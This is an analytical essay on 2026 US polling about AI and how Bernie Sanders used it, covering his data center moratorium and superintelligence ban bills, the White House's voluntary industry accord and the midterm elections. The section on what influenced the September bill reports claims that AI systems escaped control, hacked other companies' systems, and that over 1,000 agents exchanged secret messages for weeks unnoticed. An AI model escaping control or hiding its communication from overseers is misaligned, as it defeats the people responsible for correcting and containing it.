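These open questions are the starting point for the argument that opinion on AI is widely shared but weakly held. Politicians have little to fear from ignoring a demand that nearly everyone supports if hardly anyone votes on it. Views on AI also have no settled place in party politics. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI, the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33%, on the budget deficit. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which kinds of AI rules people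 preferred. That could reflect real consensus, or it could mean that party leaders haven't yet told their supporters what to think.

The large swings in support for a ban are weaker evidence that voters' views are shallow, because voters as a group ranked guardrails above a ban and a ban above no regulation, which is a consistent order.

The best reply is that many people feel strongly about data centers. In the follow-up poll, 43% strongly opposed a hypothetical one in their community, almost as many as the 49% who strongly opposed the war with Iran, and only 7% strongly supported one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that strong opposition to local data centers rose from 31% to 44% between its spring and summer rounds, while milder opposition fell slightly. Axios reports that candidates of both parties responded by backing ideas such as a pause on construction.

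Even these opinions were not very stable. The correlation between people's answers in Annenberg's two rounds was 0.55 for data centers, compared with 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. The overall shift against data centers was too large to be random, but many people were evidently still making up their minds.

It is also unclear whether anger about a local data center carries over to support for rules on AI companies. People who live near a data center can attend a zoning meeting and see the result, but few people would notice if Congress failed to require safety tests for AI models.

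The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in six states, reports that Americans are willing to vote against candidates over their positions on AI. But people can easily say so in a survey about AI, where they don't have to weigh it against other issues. A harder test would ask them to choose between two invented candidates and randomly vary the candidates' positions on AI, prices, immigration and abortion, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with regulations. If a candidate's position on AI changed people's choices even when the candidates also disagreed about prices, that would be good evidence that the opinion isn't shallow.

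## How Bernie Sanders and Congress used such polls

Around May 20, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Congress to regulate AI and cited polls in a post on X. Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wrote that 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, 97% want rules on AI safety, and 77% think entire industries will disappear. The 70% is probably the May poll's 71%, but the link can't be proved. By December, Congress had passed neither of the two bills Sanders had proposed to slow AI down.

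### Where the three figures came from

BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* quotes the post: "Maybe, just maybe, it's time Congress listened to the American people." BeInCrypto, which mainly covers cryptocurrency, and Digital Today, a Korean technology site, both credit the figures to surveys by Semafor and Gallup. Digital Today dates BeInCrypto's report to May 20. Only the 97% can be traced to Gallup, and Semafor is a news site that was reporting other organizations' polls.

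| Sanders's figure | Likely source | What the source found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% think AI is moving too fast | May poll, by way of Semafor | 71% said "too fast" |
| 97% say AI safety should be subject to rules | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | 97% agreed |
| 77% think entire industries will be eliminated | Blue Rose Research, March | 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate industries faster than new ones could be created |

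The first link is a strong inference from matching figures, since Semafor didn't name its pollster. Its short item on the AI backlash said that 70% of Americans thought the technology was moving too fast, more than half viewed it negatively, and only 18% of young people were hopeful. Axios had already put the same three findings together in its "hate wave" article, where it credited the first, as "over 70%," to the Economist/YouGov poll. Both articles also mention the Florida graduates who booed a real estate executive. Other pollsters who had asked about AI's pace by then found between 44% and 63%, so the May poll is the only known poll that fits.

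The 97% is easy to trace. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists it with its source and date, September 2025.

The 77% matches a result in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm that surveyed 6,594 people on March 11. If that is the source, Sanders changed its meaning in two ways. People said they were concerned about something, which is different from expecting it. The question also compared the industries AI would destroy with those it would create, so someone who expects as many new industries as lost ones would have no reason for concern.

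In the same Blue Rose survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. For most of those concerned about AI, the answer may have reflected a general worry about work.

The firm had also asked about AI's pace in January, in nearly the same words as the May poll but with a "not sure" option. In that poll, 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% were content with its pace and 15% were unsure. Among people with an opinion, 67% said "too fast," so Sanders's 70% would have been a fair approximation even without the May poll.

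In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an opinion article for *The Wall Street Journal*, Sanders cites a different 70%, the share of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll who expected AI to reduce job opportunities. He names the pollster there and reports the figures correctly, with one simplification. He writes that 55% think AI will do more harm than good, but Quinnipiac asked specifically about people's day-to-day lives.

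### From "too fast" to a law

The post amounts to a short argument:

1. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast.
2. Congress should follow durable majorities.
3. Therefore, Congress should regulate AI.

The first premise is well supported. Almost every national poll in 2026 that asked about AI's pace found that a majority of respondents thought it was moving too fast. Politico's poll was the exception.

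The majority held from January to September, through changes in question wording and pollster. It is harder to say whether it will last, because nine months is a short time and the majority among Republicans was slim by September.

The rest of the second premise is a view about democracy, which no poll can test. A lawmaker may believe that the public is mistaken, or that voters elect representatives to study questions that voters don't have time to study themselves. Majority opinions can also conflict. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but most also think it is at least somewhat important that the United States lead the world in AI. A law that slowed AI down might make it harder for the country to lead.

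The premise that Congress must follow majorities also counts against Sanders's own bills. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by about three to one.

Sanders would do better to argue from a weaker premise, that lawmakers at least owe voters a reason when most people have wanted rules for years and Congress has passed none. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record, he blamed the inaction on a "corrupt campaign finance system" in which AI companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars against any member who wants to protect workers or children.

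Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law. The 97% figure seems meant to show that they do want one, but it includes people who would be content with rules that companies write for themselves. Quinnipiac's finding that 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, which Sanders cited in the *Journal*, is much stronger evidence. With that figure, the argument gives Congress a decent reason to pass some AI regulation, which is all the post asked for, but it doesn't show that Congress should stop data center construction.

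### The data center moratorium

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). It would halt construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones, including work already under way.

The draft counts a site as an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Because this second test is about hardware, the ban could cover a large site even if it wasn't used for AI.

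The halt has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs
- affected communities can approve or reject a data center

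One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. These are large demands, and preventing job displacement may be the hardest to meet. If Congress stayed as deadlocked on AI as Sanders says it is, the moratorium would continue.

A pause on new data centers would slow AI only indirectly. Companies could keep training and releasing models on the computers they already had, and the effect would grow as they ran short of computing power. The pause might bring little relief for a year or two to people who say AI is moving too fast because schools or laws can't keep up, but people who object to the data centers themselves would notice it at once.

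### Banning superintelligence

The second bill would pause the development of advanced AI, permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3 and unveiled the legislation on September 23.

| | Data center moratorium (March) | Superintelligence ban (September) |
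|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Development of advanced AI, for a time, and of superintelligence, for good |
| What ends the halt | New laws passed by Congress | Safety rules and a review process set by the new department |
| Policy abroad | No exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | International agreements and export controls |

The September pause would be easier to end because an agency can write rules without another vote in Congress. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. Casar said the pause wouldn't cover all AI.

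The permanent ban would cover more than superintelligence as Sanders described it on X. He called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human," as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), also includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any AI capable of planning and carrying out the overthrow of the government. The bill would separately ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. A company could therefore break the law with a system that few people would call superintelligent, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

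About two-thirds of likely voters supported the proposal in Data for Progress's September poll, but a short survey question can't convey a definition like this one.

### The case against, and the replies

The main objection to the March bill was that it would help China. Democratic Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the moratorium "China First." Daly (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*, reports that Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who had compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag." Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the bill "idiocy" and warned that it would let Beijing pull ahead.

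The sponsors' answer was the export ban, which they argue in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. This answer is only partial, because the ban would keep American chips out of Chinese data centers but wouldn't affect chips that China makes itself. The ban would also apply from the day the bill became law, so other countries would need safeguards that the United States had not yet adopted. Many allies would presumably lose access to American chips along with China.

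The September bill relies more on diplomacy. Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection is the strongest one to both bills, because a pause in one country makes AI safer only if others don't use the time to catch up. Supporters could reply that some country has to pause first, because a race gives each one a reason to wait for the others.

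Voters may care less about the race than these senators do. In Blue Rose's March survey, 58% prioritized helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even at the expense of tech companies' profits, while 20% prioritized incentives to help America outcompete the world. But the question tied the second option to companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US," which made that option less appealing.

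The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, said a moratorium would limit internet capacity, destroy hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and deprive local governments of billions in taxes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The warning about internet capacity has some basis, since the bill's hardware test could cover large sites that do little AI work. However, existing data centers would keep running, and smaller ones without AI could still open. On costs, Ocasio-Cortez replied that data centers had already raised electricity bills.

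The White House wanted light rules and voluntary promises. Days before the March bill, it asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, protect children and limit increases in electricity costs. Trump also got companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to promise to build or buy the power their data centers need. "They need some PR help," he said of the companies. Sanders answered that voters need more than voluntary assurances. Casar made the same point about safety in September, saying that letting companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable "is not how this works in any other industry."

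Some people who worry about advanced AI also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

### Who followed Sanders?

Few politicians followed Sanders on AI itself. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported halting the technology. None said yes, almost none criticized the idea, and about half didn't respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to a critique: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

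Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. According to Common Dreams, the milder bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

When Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on data centers in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked about the idea rejected it. By the fall of 2026, candidates in both parties supported some kind of pause. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium. The Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania supported a pause, and the Democrat running in Ohio wanted a conditional one. New York had passed a one-year halt on the largest data centers. Democratic governors Josh Shapiro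 of Pennsylvania and JB Pritzker of Illinois also took a harder line on data centers than before, though neither had backed a moratorium.

### What the polls may have influenced

The March bill came before the May poll, so the poll can't have prompted it. The bill's findings quote warnings from AI executives and scientists and cite no polls. More than 100 communities had already adopted data center moratoriums by the time Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced theirs.

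The September bill also had other causes. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and exchanged secret messages for nearly two weeks before the company noticed. The announcement mentions no polls. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of AI companies later endorsed the bill. The Data for Progress poll appeared a week after the announcement, so it didn't inspire the proposal, though it may have helped to promote it.

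Public opinion is a better explanation for the change on data centers. Axios describes the candidates' new positions as a response to voters turning against the projects. Polls measured that anger, but candidates could also have heard it at town meetings, so it is hard to say how much the polls influenced them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar claim about two Republicans, saying that growing public concern led Trump to consider government reviews of AI models and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, to back protection from higher electricity prices. That is plausible, but the commentary doesn't show that either man was reacting to a poll.

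Polling had its most direct use in campaign messages. Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 videos on survey respondents and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One sample script promised a new job to anyone who lost theirs to AI. A party can use results like these to decide what to advertise, whatever its members think about the pace of AI.

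### The administration's voluntary accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

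The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, announce a timetable for technical controls and hire an outside auditor, whose work has no stated deadline. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

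The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are partly meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways." That sounds like a response to the summer's hacking incidents. The accord is poor evidence that the administration was acting on polls about pace, because none of the promises would slow AI down and Trump was still describing AI as a race in late September.

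### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Analysts disagreed about how much AI contributed. Hashim writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the victories to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

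The best evidence for a larger role is an NBC exit poll, cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can call many issues major, and the figure alone doesn't show which party those voters chose or whether they would have voted differently if AI hadn't been an issue. When pollsters let people name the most important issue themselves, hardly anyone mentioned AI.

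*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions. AI clearly had a role in the campaign. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found that Democrats ran advertisements against tech companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress or governor.

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, were active on both sides. By Gage's count, the tech industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million. Two of these groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. That record may overstate the groups' influence, because such groups often pick opponents who already look weak, and this was a very bad year for Republicans. The spending also complicates Sanders's explanation for why Congress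 hadn't acted. Industry money may well have frightened lawmakers earlier in the year, but by November members who opposed regulation had reason to fear the other side's money too.

Voters' wishes were clearest in local ballot measures on data centers, where the industry lost 40 of 41. Such votes tend to be held where people are already fighting a project, so the results don't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

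Hashim thinks the election made strong federal AI legislation much more likely. Trump can still veto such legislation, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the vote, Hashim estimated that Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, at least 11 Senate Republicans and 29 House Republicans would have to join them.

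State and local governments can stop data center construction without the president's signature. Goldman Sachs told investors after the election that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned U.S. data center capacity.
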